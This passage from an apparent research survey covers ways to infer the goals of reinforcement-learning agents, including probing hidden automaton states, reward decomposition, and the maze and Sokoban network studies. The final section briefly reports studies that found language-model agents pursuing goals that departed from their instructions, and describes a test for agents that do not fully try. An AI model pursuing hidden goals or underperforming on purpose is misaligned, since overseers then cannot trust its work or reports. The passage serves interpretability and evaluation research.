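The structure of the automaton made a large difference. In a permutation automaton, such as parity, no symbol leads from two different states to the same state, so the network can never discard information about the earlier state. Allchin generated 153 new automata, trained five agents on each, and counted a failure whenever the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state.

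| Type of automaton | Number | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 |
| Other | 50 | 20 |

This may be because a single random symbol late in the sequence makes odd and even equally likely, so the reward gives almost no information about an early choice. Most fetch-and-deliver tasks are easier in this respect. In the coffee task, for example, visiting the coffee machine leads to "has coffee" whether or not the agent had coffee before. Allchin also extracted automata from seven real records of processes such as loan applications and procurement. None was a permutation automaton, and the agents could learn them all.

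High reward without the state was rare, with only 2 of the 106 failures reaching 85% of the best possible reward. The reverse also occurred in one task, where the probe read the state well but the agents earned only 41% of the best reward. In a similar task, Allchin edited the activations to represent a different state. The agent switched to the matching action in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. In two of the five runs, then, there was no sign that the policy used the state, even though the probe could read it.

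The same edits worked in 32% to 68% of cases in seven networks that were also trained to predict the true state. A designer who has a reward machine could add this training, since the machine supplies the correct state at every step.

### Explaining which goal comes first

When an agent has several goals, a designer may want to know which one led to an action. Reward decomposition splits the Q-value into one part for each component of the reward. If "turn left" has a Q-value of 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from the target and 0.1 from saving energy, the target mattered more. *Human Decision-Making Concepts with Goal-Oriented Reasoning for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sandoval and Cruz, 2025) combines this with concept vectors, which are directions in the activations that represent a concept chosen by the user. The paper reports that the method could distinguish between agents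 trained with different concepts and priorities in a simulated movement task.

These agents were deliberately trained to learn the concepts, so testing for them is easier than finding an unknown goal. The decomposition also covers only the components written into the reward. In CoinRun, it would attribute all value to the coin, even when the agent is running to the wall.

### One goal or many tendencies

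The mouse that sometimes goes for cheese and sometimes for the corner raises the question of whether such a network has a goal at all. It might hold one representation of what it is after and work out its moves from that. Or it might have learned a collection of tendencies that different surroundings trigger. The two views make different predictions:

| Intervention | One represented goal | Context-dependent tendencies |
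|---|---|---|
| Move the represented target | The agent goes there from anywhere, even by a detour | It goes there from some places and not from others |
| Erase the represented target | The agent searches or loses direction | Another tendency takes over |

The maze results favour describing the agent in terms of tendencies. Edits to the network worked best at steering the mouse to squares near its usual path to the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues subtracted a vector representing the presence of cheese, the mouse mostly stopped going for the cheese, and in their illustrated maze it continued towards the top right. Adding the vector had no effect. A vector for the corner had an effect when added but not when subtracted. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

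A single goal could still explain part of this. An agent that values both the cheese and the corner would choose whichever is closer, but it would care about walking distance. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the researchers controlled for path length. This looks more like a reaction to nearby cheese than a calculation of its value.

The Sokoban network fits the other view better. When Bush and colleagues changed the start of a route and blocked the alternative, the network filled in the rest and still solved the level. Taufeeque and colleagues, however, describe the planning as small local rules that extend a route square by square. Both descriptions can be true of the same network. A more direct test would be to change a target's position in the activations and see whether the routes of all the boxes adjust.

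Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that the question has an objective answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and one can always describe the goal more finely. Different networks can also pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits the agent, not a property of the agent.

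To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents because the networks chose no actions and the probe used raw weights. The maze and Sokoban studies used activations instead and confirmed their findings with interventions.

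The objection about fineness is stronger, but a designer seldom needs the one true description of a goal. There is an answer to whether "at the target" or "in the bottom right room" better predicts what the agent will do when the two goals require different behaviour, and knowing that answer is enough.

### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models can write down their reasoning, which may make their goals seem easier to infer. Rajcic and Søgaard cite two studies from 2024 that examined such records and found goals that departed from the agents' instructions. They object that people have to interpret the records, and that it is unclear how often the same behaviour would occur in real use.

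Everitt and colleagues took a behavioural approach in 2025. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt's team first measures what a model can do in controlled tasks, then calculates the best result it could achieve with those abilities and compares that with its actual result. This distinguishes an agent that cannot do a task from one that doesn't fully try. However, the method measures commitment to a given goal, so it would not identify a different goal that the agent pursued instead.

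Allchin tested Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024, on the hidden automata without letting the models write out their reasoning. On the counting tasks, the probe recovered 48% to 62% of the possible gain over guessing after 8 symbols, and 13% to 25% after 24. Allchin treats this as a feasibility check. A model that can write down a running count may not need to keep it in its activations, so a designer would have to examine the text as well as the network.
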